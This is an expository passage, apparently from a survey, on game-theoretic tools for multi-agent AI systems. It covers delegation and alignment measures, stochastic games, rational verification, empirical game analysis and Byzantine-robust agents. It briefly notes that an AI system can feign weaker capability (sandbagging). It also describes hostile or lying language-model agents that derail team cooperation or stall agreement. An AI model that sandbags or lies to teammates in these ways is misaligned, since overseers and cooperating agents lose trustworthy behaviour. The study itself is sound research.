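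Collective alignment enters the theorem only through $R$, which can be set to zero if the agents' preferences are identical or the conversion rates are equal. It also has a limit of its own, on the gap between ideal and achievable welfare:

$$w_+ - w_\star \le \frac{K\sum_i m_i}{n}(1 - CA)$$

For the cars, this is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the gap between 6 and 4. The result also applies to the principals' preferences, which matters because developers can redesign agents but not the principals.

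Sourbut and colleagues describe solving all four problems as "in general, both necessary and sufficient" for good outcomes. However, perfect scores for control and capability aren't sufficient for the highest principal welfare without calibration or identical preferences among the agents. And good scores are necessary only to guarantee good outcomes, since misaligned cars may happen to take the roads their passengers like best.

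### Random games and real measurements

Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each to see how the measures behave on average. They varied one measure at a time, kept the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. In each game, they found the outcomes that agents with the given capabilities could reach and averaged the principals' welfare over them. Welfare rose with every measure, but alignment mattered more than capability. They attribute this difference to how easy it is to coordinate in small games.

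A score of 0.9 is stricter for alignment than it looks. With the scaling in these experiments, individual alignment depends on the correlation $\rho$ between an agent's payoffs and its principal's across all outcomes:

$$IA = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

An alignment score of 0.9 requires a correlation of 0.98 between the agent's payoffs and its principal's, and an agent whose payoffs are unrelated to its principal's still scores 0.29. Part of the apparent difference between alignment and capability may come from how the two are scaled.

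Further simulations covered games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and set the other measures to values between 0 and 1. The general pattern held, but the limits on welfare became looser in larger games and at lower scores. In another set of 100,000 simulated games, unequal conversion rates sometimes reduced the principals' welfare even when the agents were aligned and had no regret of their own.

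The agents in these simulations did not learn or negotiate. The researchers selected the outcomes using the definition of capability, so it is not surprising that more capability led to better results. The simulations do suggest that the worst cases in the proofs are not typical of random games, but they can't show whether the games that real agents play resemble random ones. A separate body of work scores language models on the welfare they reach in specified games.

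Applying the measures to real agents requires estimating them from limited observations. Sourbut and colleagues tested this on 100 random games with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes, and found alignment far easier to estimate than capability. We can estimate alignment by comparing the two sets of payoffs on whichever outcomes we see. Capability is harder because we have to compare what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and they may never produce the better or worse outcomes we would need to see.

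The proposed solution assumes that no payoff is negative and that we can watch the agents both alone and together. With enough observations, dividing the lowest average payoff the agents reach together by the highest then gives an upper limit on their collective capability. This limit can be far above the true value. Two cars with no collective capability and no individual errors may average anything from 3 to 4, which gives a limit of 0.75 when the true value is 0. Adding 100 to every payoff raises the limit to 0.99.

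Capability is also defined narrowly here, so an agent that could do better but doesn't try counts as incapable. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) instead defines capability as the most an AI system could do. Under that definition, a system can pretend to be weaker than it is but not stronger, so passing a hard test sets a lower limit on its capability, while failing one proves little. The difference between inability and unwillingness matters when choosing a remedy, because more training might help an agent that can't do better but could make an unwilling one more dangerous.

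We may have to decide whether to use an agent even if we can't measure its alignment or capability precisely. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats both as uncertain and examines when an agent's mix of alignment, accuracy and reach justifies delegating to it. This is closer to the decision a company faces, but the framework does not cover the agent's interactions with other companies' agents.

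### What the measures depend on

The choice of scale affects the alignment scores. For the two cars, we can compare the midpoint scaling of the worked example with the scaling in the experiments, which subtracts the average payoff and uses ordinary Euclidean length:

| | Midpoint and largest entry | Average and Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1's alignment with its passenger | 0.33 | 0.24 |
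| Car 2's alignment with its passenger | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Collective alignment of the cars | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Both scalings show that car 1 is the badly aligned one, but a rule such as "deploy only above 0.85" would accept car 2 under one scaling and reject it under the other. Midpoint scaling also breaks one of Sourbut and colleagues' conditions for a good measure, that only opposite preferences should score 0. For example, an agent with payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 across three outcomes scores 0 against a principal with payoffs of 1, 1 and −1, although their preferences are not exact opposites. The worked example uses midpoint scaling because it gives simpler numbers.

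The model also limits each principal to one agent, which excludes the common design in which one agent assigns work to several others. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) analyses that design with two ideas from economics. Adverse selection occurs when an agent has private information about itself before it gets the task. Moral hazard occurs when the supervisor can't see what the agent does afterwards. Both make it harder to tell an agent with the wrong objective from one that did the job badly.

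More agents can also help a principal. In *ALIGN* (2026), several language-model agents with their own payoffs each submit one answer, and the principal chooses among the answers. For any way of delegating to a single agent, some way of delegating to several comparable agents does at least as well for the principal in equilibrium, with the same total number of candidate answers. The result assumes that the agents' interests aren't opposed to the principal's, so alignment is still necessary.

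Delegation can also form a chain, as when a personal assistant hires a booking agent. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) distinguishes the party that gave an agent its task from the principal at the start of the chain, whose welfare counts. An agent may serve the first faithfully and still fail the principal. *History Matters* (2026) uses the term "collaborative delegation game" for agents that pass tasks down a hierarchy, which is a different problem from the one Sourbut and colleagues study.

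In their model the principals never act, so they can't choose their agents strategically. A shop owner might pick an aggressive pricing agent to make a rival back down, and the rival might then pick one too. Handing over a decision can also change the decision itself. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on delegation to AI, people act more fairly in bargaining games when they act through a programmed agent. One explanation is that the agent commits them to a plan, so they can't abandon it in anger. If so, payoffs measured while people act for themselves may not predict what they will ask an agent to do.

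Sourbut and colleagues also consider only games in which each player chooses a strategy once, and leave games with a more detailed structure of moves to future work.

The principals' welfare also leaves out anyone who has no agent. For example, if two shops' pricing agents kept prices high together, the principals' regret could be 0 no matter how much the customers paid.

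## How are time, hidden information and unknown payoffs put into a game?

Most of the games so far end after each player makes one choice, and everyone knows the payoffs. Real agents usually act many times and see only part of the situation, and often nobody has written down their payoffs. Richer specifications can include these features, and one small example of a failure is enough to compare them.

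Suppose two agents share a server. Every day, each agent runs either a light load, which earns it 3, or a heavy load, which earns it 5. Each heavy load adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the server breaks down permanently that night, after which neither agent earns anything. A payoff counts for 10% less with each day of delay, so earning 3 a day forever is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30.

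If we model a single day as a game, nothing goes wrong. The heavy load is each agent's dominant strategy, and each earns 5, the most they could get.

### When the damage comes later

A stochastic game is another name for the Markov game of the robot experiments, in which a state carries over between rounds. In the notation of Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, its parts are

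$$\langle \mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, \mathcal{T}, \{\mathcal{R}_i\}, \gamma \rangle$$

For the server, $\mathcal{N}$ is the two agents, $\mathcal{S}$ contains the states "running" and "broken", and $\mathcal{A}_i$ contains the two loads. $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state, $\mathcal{R}_i$ gives agent $i$'s earnings for the day, and $\gamma = 0.9$ is the weight of tomorrow relative to today. If an agent earns $r$ a day and the server breaks down with probability $p$ each night, the agent's total is

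$$V = r + \gamma(1-p)V = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

| | Agent 2 always light | Agent 2 always heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 always light** | 30, 30 | 15.8, 26.3 |
| **Agent 1 always heavy** | 26.3, 15.8 | 17.9, 17.9 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to choose light, and also for both to choose heavy. In the second, each agent's payoff is 12.1 lower than in the first, and the server lasts five days on average. But a log of daily earnings would show both agents doing as well as possible until the server broke, so we have to look at the whole course of play to see the failure.

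### When each agent sees part of the state

Suppose the 10 points are an average. The server is hot on one day in five, and each heavy load then adds 50 points to the chance of a breakdown. On other days, heavy loads do no harm. Each agent now gets its own temperature sensor, which never gives a false alarm. On a hot day, each sensor has a 50% chance of giving a warning, independently of the other. Neither agent sees the other's sensor or load.

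This is a partially observable stochastic game. According to *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games* (2014), it generalises the stochastic game that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The specification needs two more entries, a set of possible observations for each agent and a function $\mathcal{Z}$ that gives their probabilities. Since an agent no longer sees the state, it has to act on a belief about it. With no warning, the probability that the server is hot is

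$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8} = \frac{1}{9}$$

When the sensor gives no warning, a heavy load adds about 5.6 points to the risk instead of 10. The extra 2 it earns outweighs that added risk, whatever the other agent does. After a warning, a heavy load isn't worth the risk, so each agent's best rule is to run heavy loads unless its sensor gives a warning.

If both agents follow this rule, they get 25.3 each. If both ignored their sensors and ran light loads, they would get 30 each. Neither agent has a bad metric or a mistaken belief, since 1 in 9 is correct given what it has seen. They get less because on some hot days one agent gets a warning and holds back while the other gets none and runs a heavy load.

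If each agent could see both sensors, and both ran heavy loads only when neither sensor gave a warning, they would get 32.4 each. Messages between the agents may not achieve this, because each benefits when the other doesn't run a heavy load, so an agent without a warning has a reason to report one. A shared display that neither agent can falsify would work better.

A developer might avoid this complexity by treating the other agent as part of the environment, as Gleave and colleagues did with frozen victims, but Garrido-Merchán points out that this is no longer exact when both agents are learning. For example, while agent 2 runs only light loads, agent 1 can learn that following its sensor carries a 5% risk of breakdown per night. That risk rises to 10% once agent 2 has learned to follow its own sensor too.

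### What would have happened otherwise?

After a failure, people often want to know whether a different rule or a better machine would have prevented it. A multi-agent influence diagram, which Koller and Milch introduced in 2003, helps answer this because it shows which parts of the situation depend on which, unlike a table of payoffs. It is a graph with chance nodes for events such as a hot day, decision nodes for the agents' choices, and utility nodes for their payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses. In the server's diagram, each sensor has an arrow to its owner's load but not to the other agent's.

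*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls such a diagram a causal game if its arrows also show what causes what. The paper adds a node for each agent's decision rule and for each feature of the environment, with arrows to show which of these an agent takes into account when it chooses its rule. These additions distinguish pre-policy changes, which agents know about in advance and can respond to by choosing new rules, from post-policy changes, which happen after the agents have settled on their rules, so nobody adapts.

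The difference can be large even for the server without sensors. The table shows what agent 1 gets:

| Change | Before | Nobody adapts | Agents adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ran heavy loads; agent 1 may now run only light ones | 17.9 | 15.8 | 30 |
| Both ran light loads; better cooling halves the number of hot days | 30 | 30 | 26.3 |
| Both ran heavy loads; better cooling halves the number of hot days | 17.9 | 26.3 | 26.3 |

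Restricting agent 1 in secret makes it worse off. If agent 2 knows about the restriction, it also switches to light loads, because those are its best reply, and both agents get 30. Better cooling makes a heavy load the best choice whatever the other agent does. It therefore helps agents that were already running heavy loads and harms agents that were both running light ones. We need to know which equilibrium the agents were in to predict its effect, so a question about a causal game can have more than one answer.

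Information can similarly leave the agent that gets it worse off. If both agents run light loads and only agent 1 gets a sensor, agent 1 can increase its total from 30 to 33.1 by running heavy loads on days without a warning. But this makes the server less likely to last, so agent 2 does better by running heavy loads every day, and agent 1's total falls to 20.4. Hammond and colleagues note that information can't reduce the expected payoff of a lone decision-maker, but can hurt an agent in a game if the others know it has the information.

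The main case study is the British home insurance market, where insurers attracted new customers with low prices and charged more at renewal. The regulator proposed a ban on charging new and existing customers different prices, and expected customers to be better off on average. In a model with two insurers and real market data, new customers paid £206 before the ban and renewing customers paid £244. After the insurers adapted to the ban, one charged everyone £250 and the other charged £288. The average customer's gain from being insured fell from £52 to about £23, because many customers never switch and both insurers profited more from charging them high prices than from competing for the rest. Combining the ban with free switching brought both prices to £224 and raised the gain to £72. Because the model is very simple, it supports the general claim that adaptation can reverse a policy's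 effect more strongly than the claim that this policy would have failed.

Counterfactual questions are about something that has already happened. Suppose both agents ran heavy loads and the server broke down. Would it have survived if agent 1 had run a light load? We first infer from the evidence that the day was hot, then change agent 1's load and recalculate. One heavy load breaks a hot server half the time, so the server would have had a 50% chance of surviving. Before that day, we would have put the chance of surviving one heavy load at 90%. An investigator who used the earlier figure to blame agent 1 would overstate how much its load mattered. The calculation is harder if the agents choose at random, because we also have to assume how their random choices would have turned out in the imagined case.

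A diagram never has to be larger than the corresponding game tree and can be exponentially smaller. Ten days with the two sensors take 80 nodes in a diagram but up to about $10^{18}$ paths in a tree. But trees are clearer when some paths end early. For example, if the server breaks down on the first day, the diagram still includes loads for the other nine days.

### Stating a requirement as a formula

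Sometimes we only want to know whether a system meets a requirement, such as that the server never breaks down. Engineers have long checked such requirements in ordinary software with model checking, in which a program tests a formula against every possible run of a system. The formulas are often written in linear temporal logic (LTL), where **G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually". "The server never breaks down" becomes **G** ¬broken, and "agent 1 runs heavy loads infinitely often" becomes **GF** $h_1$.

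Testing every possible run is too strict if some of the runs would require agents to act against their own objectives. Rational verification considers only the runs that an equilibrium can produce. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, study games without chance events, so we need a slightly different server. Suppose it breaks down exactly when both agents run heavy loads on the same day, and each agent's only goal is to run heavy loads again and again. There are many equilibria, including these:

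| Equilibrium | Server survives? | Who reaches their goal? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents take turns | Yes | Both |
| Agent 1 runs heavy loads every day and agent 2 never does | Yes | Agent 1 |
| Both plan to run heavy loads every day | No | Neither |

The last row is an equilibrium because an agent that held back alone would save the server but never get a turn. The requirement therefore holds in some equilibria but not in all, so the designers cannot leave the agents to themselves, but a convention about taking turns could be enough. If it held in none, they would have to change the game itself. The requirement is also incomplete, since it allows the middle row, where agent 2 never gets a turn.

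The Equilibrium Verification Environment, a program described in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), can check whether a formula holds in at least one equilibrium or in all of them. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) covers the case where a designer controls only one of the agents, by treating one player as a leader with its own objective and a given set of strategies.

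Strategic logics don't assume that the other agents are rational. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the formula $\langle Y \rangle \psi$ means that the group of agents $Y$ can enforce $\psi$ whatever everyone else does (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2023, *Capacity ATL*). Agent 1 can guarantee the server's survival by never running a heavy load, but it can't guarantee that it reaches its own goal. The two agents together can guarantee both. These guarantees don't depend on anyone's motives, so they also cover hostile agents. Ballot and colleagues extend the logic to agents whose sets of possible actions secretly differ, such as programs running different versions of a protocol.

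Language-model agents don't fit these methods easily. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers mostly specify requirements for such agents in temporal logic, but that the models' randomness breaks the classical assumptions. Researchers then have to ask how likely a violation is. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses a lighter method that checks individual messages against fixed rules during negotiation. This can catch a forbidden message, but it can't show that every equilibrium is safe.

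Language models can also help with the formal work. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses them to turn plain-English requirements into ATL formulas, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) uses them to propose strategies, which a model checker then tests. The second use is safer because the checker rejects strategies that don't work. A translated formula, like a translated game, can be well formed but wrong.

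### How hard are the calculations?

We can solve the server game by hand, but the general problems range from hard to impossible:

| Question | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Find an equilibrium of a stochastic game with a visible state | PPAD-complete |
| Find the best joint plan for agents with a shared payoff and a hidden state, for a fixed number of rounds | NEXP-complete |
| The same with no limit on the number of rounds | Undecidable |
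| Does an LTL requirement hold in some equilibrium, if the agents' goals are LTL formulas? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| The same if the agents maximise their long-run average payoffs | PSPACE-complete |
| The same as either of the last two, if the agents have hidden information | Undecidable in general |

Adding time to a game doesn't make finding an equilibrium much harder, in the sense that the problem stays in PPAD, the same class as finding one in an ordinary payoff table. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast method for finding it. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) proved that the problem is in PPAD when agents discount future payoffs and follow rules that depend only on the current state. It remains PPAD-hard even if only one agent acts at a time.

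Hiding the state makes a game much harder to solve. The problem can be NEXP-complete, which means that provably no method is fast in every case. It can also be undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved the NEXP-completeness result for agents with a shared payoff.

The time needed for rational verification with LTL goals can grow like $2^{2^n}$ with the size $n$ of the problem. This is about 4 billion for $n = 5$ and about 18 billion billion for $n = 6$. Gutierrez and colleagues show that the problem takes only polynomial time, for a fixed number of agents, if both the goals and the requirement are in GR(1). This is a simpler fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form "if some things keep happening, others will too". The goal of running heavy loads again and again can be written in GR(1).

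Limiting the agents' memory can also help. *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014) studies two-player games in which one player sees only part of the state. Whether that player can meet a requirement with certainty is undecidable in general, but can be decided in exponential time if its strategies may use only finite memory. This restriction is mild because any real program has finite memory. But if an agent can't remember what it did or knew earlier, the game may have no equilibrium in which agents randomise separately at each decision, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that deciding whether it has one is computationally hard.

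### Estimating the payoffs by simulation

All of these methods need the game to be written down. When the payoffs are unknown but we can run the agents, or a simulation of them, we can estimate the payoffs. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of work on this approach. The analyst chooses some strategies, simulates combinations of them many times, and enters the average results in a payoff table called the empirical game. The analyst then solves this game in the usual way. One such study helped explain why trading programs in a 2003 tournament went through bouts of ruinous price cutting.

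To measure how stable a set of strategies $\sigma$ is, Wellman and colleagues use its regret, the most that any player could gain by switching alone:

$$\epsilon(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{s'_i \in S_i} \big[u_i(s'_i, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\big]$$

This regret is zero at an equilibrium, but $S_i$ contains only the strategies the analyst has simulated, which are usually a small part of what the agents could do. It differs from the welfare regret used for delegation games, which compares the outcome with the best the whole group could have had.

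Suppose an analyst studies the server with sensors but simulates only "always light" and "always heavy". The result is the two-by-two table from before. Running light loads is an equilibrium with a regret of zero and the highest payoffs, so the analyst might conclude that the server is safe once the agents have settled on light loads. But an agent that runs heavy loads unless its sensor gives a warning gets 33.1 against a partner that always runs light ones. The true regret is therefore at least 3.1. Adding the missing strategy changes the whole analysis:

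| Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2 always light | Agent 2 always heavy | Agent 2 heavy unless warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always light** | 30 | 15.8 | 20.7 |
| **Always heavy** | 26.3 | 17.9 | 21.3 |
| **Heavy unless warned** | 33.1 | 20.4 | 25.3 |

The new strategy is dominant, so neither of the original equilibria remains an equilibrium. The analyst could not have discovered this by simulating only the first four combinations, however many times. Similarly, KataGo's years of self-play had not produced the strategy that beat it.

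Running too few simulations can also rank the strategies wrongly. Against a partner that always runs heavy loads, "always heavy" earns only 2.1 more on average than "always light". Individual runs vary widely because the server may break down on the first day or last for weeks. With 20 runs of each, "always light" would have the higher average about a quarter of the time.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. An early study covered games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, which give up to about 3.5 billion combinations. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, which leaves at most 231 combinations.

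The policy-space response oracle (PSRO) is a popular way to find missing strategies. It solves the empirical game, searches for a strategy that does better against the solution, adds that strategy to the game and repeats. For the server, a good search would start from "always light", find "heavy unless warned", and then stop because nothing does better against that.

Recent versions use language models for the search. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) uses the prompt-space version, in which each strategy is a prompt for a language model. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes each new strategy as a short program that people can read. With repeated refinement, these programs were less exploitable than agents based on Gemma 3, a family of smaller Google models. However, the empirical game can only contain strategies that the language model generates, so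 a search that finds no profitable deviation doesn't prove that none exists.

Most empirical games are also plain tables, which leave out what each agent knew and when. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) keeps the estimated game as a tree. In the server example, a table can show that following the sensors leaves both agents with 25.3. A tree can also show the days on which only one of them had a warning.

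## What if some agents attack while the rest pursue their own interests?

In the threshold game, three agents could all reach a goal of 15 if one particular agent always chose 2 and the others chose 4. If the agent with that role is hostile, or just broken, and chooses 4, the total is 12 and every goal scores −7. Checking for a Nash equilibrium doesn't reveal this risk, because the check only covers whether a player would gain by switching, and this one loses as much as the others. A victim-and-opponent model doesn't fit either, because it has one victim with a fixed policy, while here two agents have to work out how to deal with each other as well as with the attacker.

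### Guarantees without payoffs

We could add the attacker to the game as an ordinary player with its own payoffs, as Naumov and Tao do in *Blameworthiness in Security Games* (2019) for an attack on an airport. But Halpern points out in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (2003) that a malicious agent's payoffs are usually very hard to characterise. One attacker may want to delay a decision and another to cause disagreement, and it isn't clear what number to put on either goal. Researchers who study distributed systems (groups of computers that have to work together) therefore tend to leave out the attacker's payoffs and look for procedures that work whatever the attacker does.

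Their standard problem is Byzantine agreement. Up to $t$ of $n$ soldiers are traitors, and each soldier initially prefers to attack or to retreat. The loyal soldiers must all reach the same decision. If everyone is loyal and has the same preference, the decision must match it. A soldier with a crash fault follows the procedure until it stops sending messages. A soldier with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including lying, telling different soldiers different things and conspiring with other traitors. Byzantine faults include accidents as well as malice, since a garbled message can do the same harm as a lie.

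If soldiers can fail only by crashing, and all act in step, a simple procedure works. Each soldier passes on everything it has heard for $t+1$ rounds, then attacks if it has heard of anyone who prefers to attack. With at most $t$ crashes, at least one of these rounds has none, and after that round all the remaining soldiers know the same things. A single liar can defeat this procedure by waiting until the last round and then telling only one soldier that somebody wants to attack.

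With Byzantine faults, agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the soldiers are traitors. Three soldiers, for example, can't cope with one traitor. If the first tells you to attack and the second claims that the first told it to retreat, one of them is lying, but you can't tell which. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no procedure without randomness can guarantee agreement even against a single crash, because the others can't tell a crashed soldier from a slow one.

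### Resilience and immunity

These guarantees deal with traitors, but they assume that loyal soldiers follow the procedure even when they could gain by abandoning it. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes two conditions that cover both problems. A set of strategies is $k$-resilient if no group of up to $k$ players can gain by deviating together. It is $t$-immune if up to $t$ players can do anything at all without making any of the others worse off. Resilience goes back to work by Robert Aumann in 1959, while Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern defined immunity in 2006. *Gamu Blue* (2024) writes immunity as

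$$U_i(s'_T, s_{-T}) \ge U_i(s)$$

for every group $T$ of at most $t$ players, every strategy $s'_T$ that the group might use, and every player $i$ outside it. We can check this without knowing what the attackers want, because the condition only contains the payoffs of the players outside $T$.

Halpern illustrates the two conditions with two games, here with ten players. In the first, each player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the other eight get 0. In every other case, everybody gets 0. Everybody choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. But two players who switch together double their payoffs, so the equilibrium is not 2-resilient. It isn't 1-immune either, since one spiteful player can reduce everybody's payoff to 0 by switching.

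In the second game, ten players are bargaining. If all of them stay at the table, each gets 2. If any leave, they get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is $k$-resilient for every $k$, because 2 is the most that anyone can get. But it is not 1-immune, because a single departure leaves the other nine with 0. Halpern calls this equilibrium fragile, especially in large groups. If each of the others leaves independently with the same probability, staying has a higher expected payoff than leaving only if that probability is below 7.4% with ten players, or 0.7% with a hundred.

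By contrast, a player who leaves gets 1 whatever the others do, so if everyone leaves, no number of attackers can hurt the rest. No group can gain by staying unless it includes all ten players. The players can make themselves safe, but only by giving up half their payoff.

Immunity compares what happens under attack with what the plan would otherwise have achieved, so a terrible plan can pass the test. In the threshold game with goals as payoffs:

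| Plan | Every agent's goal | Most that agents could gain by deviating | Most that one agent could cost the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 4 | 15 | 0 | 22 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| 4, 4, 4 | −7 | 22 | 0 |

The last plan is perfectly immune because it already has the worst possible result. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) relaxes the condition by allowing a loss of up to $r$. With $r = 3$, the cautious plan of 3, 3, 3 is immune to one hostile agent. It still isn't an equilibrium, but it guarantees the two honest agents a goal of at least 11, and no other plan without randomness guarantees more.

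A set of strategies that is both $k$-resilient and $t$-immune is $(k,t)$-robust. Nash equilibrium is the case $(1,0)$. Halpern notes that for any other values, a robust equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist. It may exist if the players have a mediator, a go-between they all trust. For example, in a version of Byzantine agreement where one soldier is the general, the general can give the mediator an order, and the mediator passes the same order to everyone else.

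With enough players, messages among themselves can replace the mediator. The table applies the results that Halpern summarises to a coalition of two selfish players and one player who might do anything:

| What the players have | Condition | Players needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | $n > 3k + 3t$ | 10 |
| Known payoffs, and a punishment that hurts everyone | $n > 2k + 3t$ | 8 |
| A channel that everyone hears | $n > 2k + 2t$ | 7 |
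| Cryptography | $n > k + 3t$ | 6 |
| Cryptography, and a way to verify who signed a message | $n > k + t$ | 4 |

The last three results are approximate, so a player might still gain a tiny amount by deviating. The table suggests that verified identities would be especially valuable to a small group of agents with different owners.

### The price of malice

Immunity requires that attackers do no damage at all, which is often impossible. In *When Selfish Meets Evil* (2006), Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer measure how much damage attackers do. Their price of malice compares the worst equilibrium when some players are attackers with the worst equilibrium when all players are selfish. The price of anarchy instead compares the outcome among selfish players with the best achievable outcome. They count only the selfish players' costs, because an attacker could otherwise raise the total by hurting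 itself.

Their example is a network in which each computer's owner can pay 1 for antivirus software. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected neighbour. If $k$ of the $n$ computers are in the same unprotected cluster, each has a $k/n$ chance of infection, which would cost its owner $L$. Malicious owners claim to have installed the software but haven't.

For example, in a ring of twelve computers with $L = 4$, an unprotected computer in a cluster of $k$ expects to lose $k/3$. In the worst equilibrium without attackers, every fourth computer has the software, and the rest form clusters of three. Each computer either pays 1 for the software or expects to lose 1, so the total cost is 12. If one of the supposedly protected computers is malicious and lacks the software, it joins two clusters into one of seven. The other eleven computers then face a total cost of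 19, so the price of malice is 19/12, or about 1.6.

Now suppose the owners know there is one liar but not where it is, and each prepares for the worst case. In one equilibrium, every second computer has the software, and the total cost for the eleven honest computers is 8.3. In the worst equilibrium, it is 10.3. The price of malice is therefore about 0.86, so the group does better with a known threat than with no threat. If everybody believed in a liar that didn't exist, the total cost with every second computer protected would be 8, the lowest possible for the ring.

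Fear helps here because antivirus software also protects the neighbours, and selfish owners buy too little of it. Moscibroda and colleagues call the improvement the Fear Factor. For the rectangular grids they study, they prove only that it can't exceed about 27, so an improvement is possible but not proven. They also show that when owners don't suspect any liars, the damage grows roughly with the square of the number of liars, as long as there are few of them. On a ten-by-ten grid with $L = 10$, for example, four well-placed liars can raise the total cost from 100 to 316.

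The benefit also depends on how players act when they are afraid. In Halpern's bargaining game, if players fear that one person will leave, they should all leave first, so a rumour is enough to halve their payoffs.

Attackers can also keep a group from ever reaching a stable state by repeatedly announcing that they have installed the software, then that they have removed it. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that two attackers can always do this in the virus game if the others don't suspect them. A single attacker can do it in a chain of computers, but not in a network where every computer is connected to every other.

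### When any teammate might be hostile

Preparing for the worst is wasteful if most teammates are loyal. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), each agent instead estimates who is hostile and acts on that estimate. As in Harsanyi's method, the game starts with a chance move that makes each agent either loyal or hostile. Loyal agents share a payoff, which hostile agents try to minimize. Agents can't see each other's types, but they can update their beliefs by watching what the others do.

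In training, there was a 50% chance that no agent was hostile, and otherwise each was equally likely to be the hostile one. In a team of four, a loyal agent should therefore start by giving each teammate a 1 in 7 chance of being hostile. Suppose that loyal agents make a certain strange move 10% of the time and hostile ones 80% of the time. If a teammate makes that move once, the probability that it is hostile rises to 57%, and a second time raises it to 91%.

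Li and colleagues compare agents that plan with the original odds throughout (*ex ante*) to agents that plan with their updated beliefs (*ex interim*). A simplified version of one of their test games shows the difference. Two agents play 100 rounds and score a point whenever they choose the same action. Loyal partners can agree on an action and score 100. A hostile partner always chooses the other action, so the score is 0 unless the loyal agent starts choosing at random, which earns about half a point per round.

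With the training odds, a loyal agent in a team of two estimates a 1 in 3 chance that its partner is hostile. If it never updates this estimate, its best plan is to take the agreed action in every round, which scores 67 on average. If it switches to random choices after the first mismatch, it averages about 83.

Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, updating does at least as well against the worst possible attacker, because the agents' beliefs converge on the truth. This guarantee helps little if the first hostile act does permanent damage. In the server example, an attacker could run light loads until the server was hot, and give no sign of hostility before causing a breakdown.

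The researchers also tested their method in a food-collecting game and in the video game StarCraft II, where four units fought three enemies and one of the four might be hostile. As in the Go experiments, they froze the trained team and then trained a new attacker against it. They also tried random behaviour, noisy observations and attackers trained against other teams. On average across these threats, the method beat the alternatives by 5.8% in the simple matching game, 5.9% in food collecting and 25.5% in StarCraft. Against the attackers trained specifically to beat it, the method did about as well as agents that knew who was hostile. When no agent was hostile, it cooperated about as well as a standard method.

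A StarCraft battle shows what can go wrong when agents don't update their beliefs. The hostile unit moved forward, and two damaged units retreated as if a teammate were coming to take their place. This left another weak unit exposed, and the enemy destroyed it immediately. But each test had only one attacker, which couldn't change sides, so the results don't show how the method would cope with a conspiracy.

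### Language-model teams with a bad member

Language models seem slow to stop cooperating with a teammate that lies. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) describes models playing repeated rounds of a stag hunt, which has the same structure as Halpern's bargaining game. Everyone does best if the whole group hunts stag, but each agent can play safe by hunting hare. One agent always announced stag and then hunted hare, so the group could never succeed. Nearly all the others hunted stag in the first round. Far fewer did in the second, but the rate levelled off at around 30 to 40%, with those agents still giving up the safe payoff for a hunt that had failed every time. When the bad agent lied only some of the time, cooperation declined more gradually.

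Agreement can be difficult even without a hostile member. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of language-model agents to settle on a number. The agents had no preference about the number, but they still didn't agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. A few Byzantine agents lowered the success rate further. Most failures were stalls or timeouts rather than agreement on a corrupted value. An attacker may therefore be able to stop a team from meeting a deadline without persuading any agent to accept a corrupted value.

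*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that language-model agents can fail to agree even when fewer than a third of them are hostile, a level at which a suitable procedure would in theory guarantee agreement. The models were improvising rather than following such a procedure, so the guarantee did not apply. Adding a classical filter, which discards extreme values before combining the rest, restored agreement in networks where every agent hears every other and improved it in sparser networks that met the theory's conditions.

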